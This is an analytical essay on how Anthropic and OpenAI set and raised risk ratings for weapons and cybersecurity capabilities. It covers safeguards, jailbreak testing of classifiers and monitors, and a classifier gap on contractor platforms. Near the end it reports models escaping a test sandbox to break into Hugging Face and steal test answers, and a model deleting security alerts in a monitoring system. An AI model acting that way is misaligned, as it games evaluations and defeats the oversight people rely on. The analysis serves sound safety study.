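Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that a developer may gain a lot by warning about its own model. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering its Claude Mythos model to only a few organisations while warning of its hacking skill. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to selling bomb shelters to people one was about to bomb, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people in technology use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in fewer hands.

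Altman's point has some force, because buyers learn from the warning that the model is powerful, and the restriction makes access scarce. But his evidence was the sales arrangement, and he did not show that Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do. He was also speaking as a competitor who promised broader releases. By September his own company was restricting Astra's strongest hacking tools to a small group, so either the accusation applies to OpenAI as well or there are good reasons for such restrictions.

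A reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, argues that warnings about existential risk set Anthropic apart from its competitors and did it very little harm for five years. Its example is Coxon, an employee who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety. One recruit is weak evidence, but such a reputation could plausibly help with hiring in a field where many researchers worry about the technology.

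Regulation can also favor a large developer, which can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales than a small rival can. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, cites the Hugging Face break-in to support security requirements for AI developers, firms that host models, businesses that build on them, and users. But the break-in really happened, it embarrassed OpenAI, and the proposed rules would bind OpenAI too. Using evidence of danger to argue for regulation, as OpenAI does here, is different from exaggerating the danger to hurt competitors.

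These benefits can change when a developer escalates. If a declaration is worth B to the developer whether or not its model has crossed the threshold, and the developer bears the whole cost of a false alarm, its escalation point becomes (C − B) / (C + bM). In the one-tenth example, a benefit of six-sevenths of C would lower the escalation point from 33% to 4.8%, where society would want it. With a larger benefit, the developer would escalate too early, and if B exceeded C, it would declare every model dangerous.

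A developer can get much of the publicity of a higher rating without declaring one. OpenAI could have announced Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and left the model at High. A company can also talk about catastrophe in general terms, as Anthropic does in its prospectus, without triggering any safeguards. A higher rating that disrupts a developer's work may still be the best advertisement, because any developer can publish impressive scores but few would pause their work to support a boast.

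The marketing motive for declaring a higher risk level should be strongest when customers want the dangerous skill. Businesses will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software, but very few customers want help with a biological weapon, and nobody wants a model that might sabotage its owner. Declaring a higher level early is therefore weaker evidence of caution in cybersecurity than in biological weapons or sabotage.

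### Who decides, and under what pressure

The people who recommend risk ratings need enough standing to press for a higher one even when it would hurt the company. According to a disputed *Financial Times* report, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and gave the team's subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI had called the change "streamlining" before its share offering. A spokesperson later told Engadget that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget apologised for its own story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led preparedness.

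Constantin disagreed, noting that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of work by subject. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether several leaders under a head of safety still make up a team. Late ratings depend more on whether someone has the job of comparing the evidence across subjects and arguing for a higher level. By OpenAI's account, that could be Jain. OpenAI's staff concluded on 6 August, about a week after the reported change, that they could not rule out Critical for Astra, so the company could still escalate after the reorganisation. However, they made that decision soon after a highly public break-in, and a less publicised case would be a harder test of the company's ability to escalate.

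Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Whatever their reasons for leaving, a newcomer may find it harder than an established leader to tell colleagues that a launch must wait.

Competition clauses let a developer relax its safeguards if rivals are less careful. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's clause widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version applied if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own, though it also promised to press the US government to act. Such a clause makes a higher rating less burdensome,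 so a developer has less reason to avoid it. But it also makes the rating less protective, and Williams and Freund warn that relying on the clause would tempt a developer to argue that its model adds little to the existing risk even when it adds a lot. In the other direction, the current policy commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable.

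Selling shares to the public adds investors who expect growth. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. A delayed model could leave the company paying for capacity it can't fill. Anthropic also told investors that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and test safety measures. Mowshowitz interprets its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if that fails. If he is right, Anthropic's commercial goal is very close to one of its own capability thresholds.

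A share offering can also make a company more candid. The State of AI points out that warnings in a prospectus are legal statements, for which management is liable to people deciding whether to buy. Shareholders may later sue an executive who hides a known danger. But companies can meet their duty to disclose with broad warnings that don't show whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

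### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

Laws such as California's make developers publish safety frameworks and can penalise them for not following them. This gives developers a reason to write their frameworks less precisely. If a framework promised extra safeguards once a model scored 70% on a named test, a regulator could use the score to prove a breach, whereas if it promised them once a model "significantly increases" a risk, the developer could dispute whether the increase was significant. Enforcement also makes declaring a higher level riskier for the developer, because it takes on duties it could be penalised for missing.

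A dispute from February 2026 illustrates both effects. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this, saying that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify it (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI faced the disputed duty only because it had declared the higher level, but the ambiguity gave it a defence.

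The law can't have caused that ambiguity, because OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and the law took effect in January 2026. Vague wording was common before anyone could enforce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the policies against a list of criteria, gives one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. That developer referred only to capabilities that could "threaten national security" or endanger public safety at scale, surely in part because nobody knows how to quantify such risks reliably.

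Dropping the penalties would not make precise promises more valuable, because a developer could then break them without legal penalty. Vague wording is also risky for the developer, which can't be sure how a court will read it, and it leaves staff without a clear standard when a launch date is near. Some flexibility is still useful because it lets a developer escalate on evidence that no test was designed to find. A regulator could preserve that flexibility and still require each framework to name some results that oblige the developer to act. Vaguer wording could then add to those duties but never replace them.

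## Anthropic's weapons thresholds and the stricter safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is the best-known case of a developer escalating before it had proof, and Anthropic has since had to judge much stronger models against nearly the same threshold.

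### A decision made one model ahead

Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the older standard, ASL-2. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged Sonnet 3.7 to be "sufficiently far below" the weapons threshold. But the model had improved somewhat on proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of a weapons project, and Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. After the launch, it decided to give its next most advanced model the ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and it expected the first version to need a lot of correction.

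The decision left time for a trial run. Anthropic added the new classifiers to Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them, and then ran a bug bounty on the classifiers with the company HackerOne.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. Anthropic mentions stronger results on virus acquisition tasks and better tool use over long pieces of work. It also found the model's behaviour more concerning in expert red-teaming, where specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's account of the decision gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

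Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched alongside Opus 4, was a more modest improvement over Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold and kept it under ASL-2. The tests therefore distinguished the two models, but they had limited influence on the choice for Opus 4 because Anthropic had already decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model. Their main effect was to rule out a return to ASL-2, since Anthropic could no longer argue that it was enough.

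Anthropic's policy also left it little choice. According to its announcement, the company had to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Because the evaluation of Opus 4 was unfinished, Anthropic could either release the model under ASL-3 or hold it back until the evaluation was done. Anthropic fairly described its choice as erring on the side of caution, but that caution was partly due to the rule, which put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe.

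### What the new level consisted of

One half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that a thief would have to move a conspicuous amount of data or take a long time over it. (Anthropic had edited the policy itself on 14 May, in the same month as the launch.)

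The other half makes the model harder to misuse. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts and concluded that a model would add to the danger mostly by helping someone through many steps over a long period, so a single leaked fact matters little. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences on request after request.

To build the classifiers, Anthropic first sorted possible uses into those it prohibits, those that may be legitimate but relate to weapons, and those that are clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained language models on these examples to block the harmful ones. A slower system then reviews the traffic for what the classifiers missed and for harmless requests they blocked. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic generates many variants of it and retrains the classifiers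 on them, a process it expects to take days or weeks.

Anthropic acknowledged gaps in the first version. The classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Red-teaming and the bug bounty revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it found remedies for them.

Anthropic expected computing costs to rise only moderately. The classifiers also blocked some legitimate questions from biologists, and this problem lasted. In 2026 the company retrained the biology classifier for a later model, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the retrained classifier triggered on far fewer harmless requests than it had at launch.

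These burdens look small beside OpenAI's pause for Astra, largely because Anthropic had already built the classifiers. Without them, a false alarm over Opus 4 would have delayed the launch instead of just using some computing power and annoying some customers. Anthropic also made a false alarm less damaging by announcing that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, avoid changes they might have to reverse.

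### Early or late?

Anthropic escalated before it had proof. Whether it escalated before a model had the capability is a separate matter, and nobody knows the answer.

The written record mostly favours Anthropic. Its warning after Sonnet 3.7 concerned models it had not yet released, so the warning doesn't show that it acted late. Once it could no longer rule out that a particular model had reached the threshold, it applied the higher level of safeguards when it released that model. Its account describes no period in which it conceded that a released model might have crossed the threshold but kept the old safeguards.

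The judgment on Sonnet 3.7 is harder to assess because "sufficiently far below" is not a probability. Anthropic's staff could believe that a model was below the threshold while giving it a 5% chance of being above, which is enough to justify escalating if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But the safeguards were less ready in early 2025, which would have justified requiring a somewhat higher probability before escalating. The later result for Sonnet 4 offers some reassurance, because if a somewhat stronger model still did not approach the threshold, Sonnet 3.7 probably had not crossed it. However, the same company made both judgments with similar tests, so an error in the tests could have affected both.

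When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating whether the model had passed the threshold, and it seems never to have settled the question. In April 2026 it published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, and wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether this model passed the threshold, which by then covered only chemical and biological weapons. Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information and might save even experts substantial time. If Anthropic can't say whether Mythos Preview has passed the threshold, it can hardly have shown that Opus 4 had. If it had shown that Opus 4 had not, it could have removed the protections, as it had said it might, but it applied similar ones to its later models.

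Once its safeguards are working, Anthropic has less reason to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. It wrote in the same system card that when it already has the protections needed to keep a risk low, it may examine that question in less detail, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. This is a sensible use of its experts' time, but it also means that nobody can tell whether the May 2025 decision was a correct alarm or a false one. A developer could escalate this way for years without learning whether its threshold for acting was too low or too high, and its customers would have to put up with the safeguards throughout.

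### Why the evidence arrives late

Anthropic has a name for the position it reached with Opus 4, between a failed rule-out and a positive finding: the "zone of ambiguity".

Developers enter this zone when models start to pass their quick tests, which are mostly automated questions and tasks. These tests work well as long as models fail them, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a pathogen is unlikely to guide a novice through growing one. As models improve, they reach the top of the scale and saturate the tests. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a novice also needs equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill, and the tests don't measure how far the model can make up for a lack of them. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had saturated many of Anthropic's most concrete and objectively scored tests. The company wrote that what remained involved "more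 fundamental uncertainty".

An uplift trial measures more directly how much a model could help someone with weapons work. Researchers give people a task related to weapons, let some of them use the model, and compare their work with what people can do without it. The result depends a good deal on the baseline. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. If it compared each model only with the one before, every release might seem to add little, even as the total help grew large enough to pass a threshold.

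Such trials take time, and those in which novices do real laboratory work take the longest. Anthropic released Opus 4 only three months after Sonnet 3.7. A six-month laboratory trial that began on the day of Sonnet 3.7's release would have produced its results three months after Opus 4 had replaced Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic's strongest model.

A late trial result is useful mainly if it shows danger. If novices given an old model make real progress towards a weapon, its more capable successor can presumably help them at least as much. If they fail, the result shows that the old model was safe but reveals little about the new one. Slow trials can therefore hardly ever show that the newest model is safe. A developer that waits for them before raising its risk level will raise it too late, and one that raises it first will rarely get the evidence it would need to lower it again.

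The delay also affects the testing of a single model. Red-teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot, a copy saved partway through training. It then used automated tests to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the finished model in the relevant ways. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a kind of test that has become less able to distinguish between strong models. Two versions that both score near the maximum could still differ in how much they help someone with a long project.

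Anthropic could accept this uncertainty for known weapons because it had safeguards available and could leave them on. But it still had to argue that its models had not reached a second, higher weapons threshold.

### Ruling out the next threshold

The higher threshold concerns weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and involves people better equipped than the novices in the lower threshold. An earlier version of the policy described a model that would bring a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. By April 2026, the policy described a model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support.

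Before Anthropic could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to rule out the need for the higher standard, ASL-4, and it announced that it had done so. Until the third edition of February 2026, its policy required such a decision for every model, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Under the third edition, Anthropic still had to address whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new rules, and its system card describes in detail how the company ruled out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic asked whether the model could match a top research team or specialised laboratory. Expert red-teamers compared its scientific abilities with those of sources and specialists of differing quality. They were impressed by how well it combined published findings, sometimes from several fields, but much less impressed when a task called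 for a new approach. The model tended to over-engineer its plans, misjudged how complex a workable experiment should be, and struggled to tell feasible ideas from infeasible ones.

In an uplift trial, biology PhDs then tried to construct the same catastrophic scenarios the experts had used, and Anthropic had their plans assessed for feasibility. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did a model working on its own with tools. Experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this to mean that the model strengthens abilities people already have but does not make up for the ones they lack.

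Two other results were less reassuring. In a separate trial, participants using Mythos Preview did better than with earlier models at developing a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus already described in published research. Mythos Preview was also the first Claude model to come close to leading experts on a test of modelling and designing biological sequences. But it did worse than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on one automated test of evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material.

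Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not pass the higher threshold, because the model was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad. It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, but "with substantial uncertainty", and it was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. That last doubt matters because the threshold is partly about teams that have experts. The trial provides good evidence that Mythos Preview does not turn a PhD biologist into a master weapons designer, but much less evidence about how far it would help someone who already is one.

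The conclusion also depended on how one reads "significantly help". Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already significantly helped such teams by making them more productive. It had in mind something more like constant access to a world-leading expert. This is a plausible reading of the threshold, since a good search engine also makes people more productive. But Anthropic offered this reading in the same document in which it used it to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A conclusion that depends on the developer's reading of its own threshold is weaker than one that would hold on any reading.

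By August, when Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models up to 15 July, it had reworded the threshold to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its models may give the relevant people significant uplift but still do not meet the new threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, again with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

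Anthropic said "not crossed" for Opus 4, for Mythos Preview and for the models of August 2026, but it was not answering the same question each time, so a martingale test cannot be used. Its reasons still suggest that the models were getting closer to the original threshold, or had reached it on some readings. In April it based its conclusion on weaknesses in scientific judgment, an ability that developers are working hard to improve, and in August it accepted that its models might be giving significant uplift.

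### Eleven months without the classifiers

The August Risk Report also disclosed a gap in the safeguards for the lower threshold. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the ASL-3 classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any conversations on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. According to the report's figures, as given by The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The great majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, as ordinary users can.

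The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no one could later find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had described its slower, after-the-fact monitoring as an important backstop for the classifiers. A backstop is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the system it supports. Two independent layers that each miss one harmful conversation in ten would together miss one in a hundred, but here the same flag disabled the blocking and the log that a reviewer would have needed.

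Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers described in the lower threshold. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a vendor to hire them before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer. Asking a model for dangerous information would then have looked like part of the job.

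To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

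The review is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened. It would be better evidence if outsiders knew how often Sonnet 5 misses a harmful conversation, especially one disguised as ordinary research. Staff also read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, so they could have missed an attacker in a red-teaming role whose conversation was among the other 348. And the review came too late to stop anyone. The classifiers were supposed to interrupt dangerous conversations in progress, but they did not cover these 50,000 people until eleven months after Anthropic declared that ASL-3 was in force.

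Anthropic raised the level promptly in May 2025, but this did not bring prompt protection everywhere. Someone who looked only at that date would call the escalation a success, which is probably right for the public version of Opus 4. For the contractors' conversations, however, the effect on the classifiers was the same as if Anthropic had not escalated until April 2026.

The gap also undermined Anthropic's later risk estimates. The company published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and now admits that the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It has revised its estimate for that month from "very low" to "low". Its April assessment of Mythos Preview called the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and referred to the February report for its reasons.

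A second failure on the same platforms was discovered after an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two weeks it included Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and says that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

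Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would reveal them. Rivals have published nothing comparable about their own safeguards, according to The Next Web, so their silence is no evidence that they have done better. Anthropic inferred from the discovery that it is now more likely to have other problems of the same kind that it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz points to one it had already missed. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to check its records.

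## OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings, from High to Critical

In 2025 OpenAI raised its rating for biological weapons much as Anthropic did, by preparing before it had a model that needed the higher level. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI warned about the danger in June, and in July it rated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High. OpenAI still hasn't established that its models can give novices the help that this level describes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published fourteen months later, calls the biology rating precautionary and says laboratory trials may change it. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated.

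In cybersecurity OpenAI went from "not High" to Critical in less than ten months. These are the company's own dates:

| Date | OpenAI's step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on hacking exercises | |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76%, but OpenAI doesn't rate it High | about three months |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could be High | 22 |
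| 5 February 2026 | It treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 57 |
| 7 August 2026 | It can't rule out Critical for Astra | 183 |
| 1 September 2026 | It rates Astra Critical | 25 |
| 3 September 2026 | It releases Astra | 2 |

### Was the November 2025 model already High?

In the hacking exercises, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI counts an exercise as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve tries, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score of 76% is the share it could solve with repeated attempts and gives little indication of how reliable it was. Part of the gain came from a technique called compaction, which lets a model condense its earlier work and continue when it would otherwise reach the limit on how much text it can process at once.

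OpenAI's framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model could do this by automating complete attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would matter in a real operation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains why the company thought the model fell short of a High rating. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tested for exploits with capture-the-flag challenges, for complete attacks with an emulated network called Cyber Range, and for consistency with CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications. OpenAI regarded excellent results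 on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The model missed the required standard on capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench, and it failed the most sophisticated Cyber Range scenario.

The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High. It also asked for harder tests and faster work on safeguards. OpenAI said it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

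Outside testing supported the decision. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found the model's hacking ability similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. However, Irregular didn't have time to experiment much with compaction, the technique OpenAI credited with much of the improvement, so its results may understate what the model could do.

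One weakness in OpenAI's reasoning is that a model can meet its definition of High by doing either of two things, but its tests required three skills together. A model that automatically found and exploited important flaws, but made mistakes along the way, would arguably fit the second half of the definition and still fail on consistency. OpenAI answered that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks. That is reasonable for an attacker who must stay hidden inside one company's network for weeks, but less convincing for one who can try the same attack on a thousand companies and needs only a few to succeed.

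GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was probably below High, given Irregular's results. But if missing a High model was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the escalation formula would have allowed a lower rating only if OpenAI put the chance that the model was High below about 5%. OpenAI published no estimate of that chance. It also didn't concede that this model might be High, and its warning about the near future concerned later models, so the written record doesn't show a predictable lag.

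Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could be High. It also described High differently from the framework. A High model could develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion sounds harder to meet than the framework's wording, and the second sounds easier, because assisting with an attack takes less capability than automating it. A model could therefore count as High under one text but not the other.

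OpenAI released another coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, that December. Despite the new planning assumption, it again found the model very capable in cybersecurity but did not rate it High.

### High without proof

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without deciding whether it had reached that threshold. It was the company's first model to reach the required scores, which OpenAI called canary thresholds, on all three tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman was less careful in his announcement, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

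GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on Cyber Range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one scenario, the model had to detect that a server was running altered software, find a copy of it, work out how it functioned and take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

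The new model performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the other two tests, matching it on capture-the-flag and scoring 90% to its 87% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If OpenAI based that judgment on CVE-Bench, the passing score lay between 87% and 90%. The test consisted of 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the models differed by about three successful attempts out of 102, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

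Irregular's tests also showed little sign of a jump in capability. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% at evading defences. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 had scored 100%, 80% and 53%, though Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks with many stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High rating "a conservative deployment posture".

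These results suggest that the February rating was prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they cast some doubt on the earlier ratings. If the new model was only slightly better than GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the three tests, OpenAI could hardly have been certain in December that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High. Any delay probably did little harm, because GPT-5.2-Codex came out only weeks before the rating changed and much of the work on safeguards was already under way.

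OpenAI said that work had taken months. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower model judges whether they are dangerous. OpenAI also tracks suspicious accounts, and people who often use the riskier features must verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

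OpenAI knew at launch that a skilled team could defeat one of its main safeguards within days. Its red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the slower monitor and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over its own testers' findings, because an attacker would also have to get past the other defences. The safeguards that came with a High rating therefore reduced the danger without removing it.

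### The dispute over February's safeguards

Before a model rated High for cybersecurity is used internally at large scale, OpenAI's framework requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour, in addition to safeguards against misuse. OpenAI didn't claim to have that protection for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but it reviewed actions only after they happened, and it admitted that this would not be adequate for a full safeguards report on internal use.

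Within five days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's defence that the extra safeguards were due only when High cyber skill occurred together with long-range autonomy. Such autonomy is the ability to complete a dangerous project over a long period without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it in tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

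The wording gives OpenAI some support. OpenAI's description of the dangers of a High cyber model says that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring would be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the list of required safeguards beside that description doesn't include this condition. Another part of the framework already requires a misalignment report for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area, so the cyber rule would add very little if it applied only to the same combination. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The critics' reading of the text is more convincing, though OpenAI may still be right about what it meant.

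The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped rankings for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A US government team that tested the model reported that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That result doesn't meet the framework's definition of autonomy, which includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, but it should have made OpenAI less sure that the model lacked autonomy.

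OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It escalated on hacking skill because it could not rule out the higher level, but it omitted the extra safeguards for autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to need them. If it had applied the first standard to both, then in February it would have had to delay large-scale internal use or build better monitoring.

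### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Astra was not involved.

Several experts thought the models had met the definition of Critical, which has two alternative conditions:

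- The model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading would put the models at Critical, since they had spent a weekend trying different ways into Hugging Face and had combined several unknown flaws. He acknowledged that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the flaws may not have included the most severe kind. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about whether the models were Critical but promised a technical report after its review.

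The second condition fits the attack better than the first, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But it also requires a hardened target and a new strategy, and one break-in doesn't show that a model can do the same to other well-defended organisations. A finding of "Critical cannot be ruled out" would have needed much less evidence. OpenAI reached that finding for Astra about two weeks after the experts spoke. Its announcement repeated that it had assessed Sol as High, but didn't explain why the break-in left that rating unchanged. If OpenAI was late to escalate to Critical, the delay most likely concerns the two models in the July attack.

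An attack by models below Critical doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had set the Critical line too high. The framework reserves its levels for severe harm, and the break-in fell far short of that. OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of accident, since the framework lists sandbox escapes among the dangers of High, the level Sol already had. The failure was mainly in the safeguards for High, or in how widely OpenAI applied them.

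OpenAI has since said it believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, customers' use of the models was better protected than OpenAI's own tests. Before the incident, its monitoring concentrated on internal use of its strongest models and on its largest training runs, and it didn't cover every test in which a model used tools. OpenAI's decision to extend its new monitoring down to Sol's level suggests it thinks that models below Critical also need such protection during development. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High level in cybersecurity as vague and said that Critical sounded "extremely high". A wide gap between the two levels makes the precautions a developer takes with High models more important.

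The break-in also depended on the models' inclination to use their skill where they shouldn't, which neither level measures directly. A small sign of this appeared in February, during a Cyber Range exercise. GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log that the testers had exposed by mistake, used it to enter the security monitoring system, and deleted the alerts that its attack had set off. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar tricks. The testers had asked it to evade defences, so this was closer to ingenuity than disobedience. But it showed that a model might treat the test's own infrastructure as part of the target, as two models did on a much larger scale in July.

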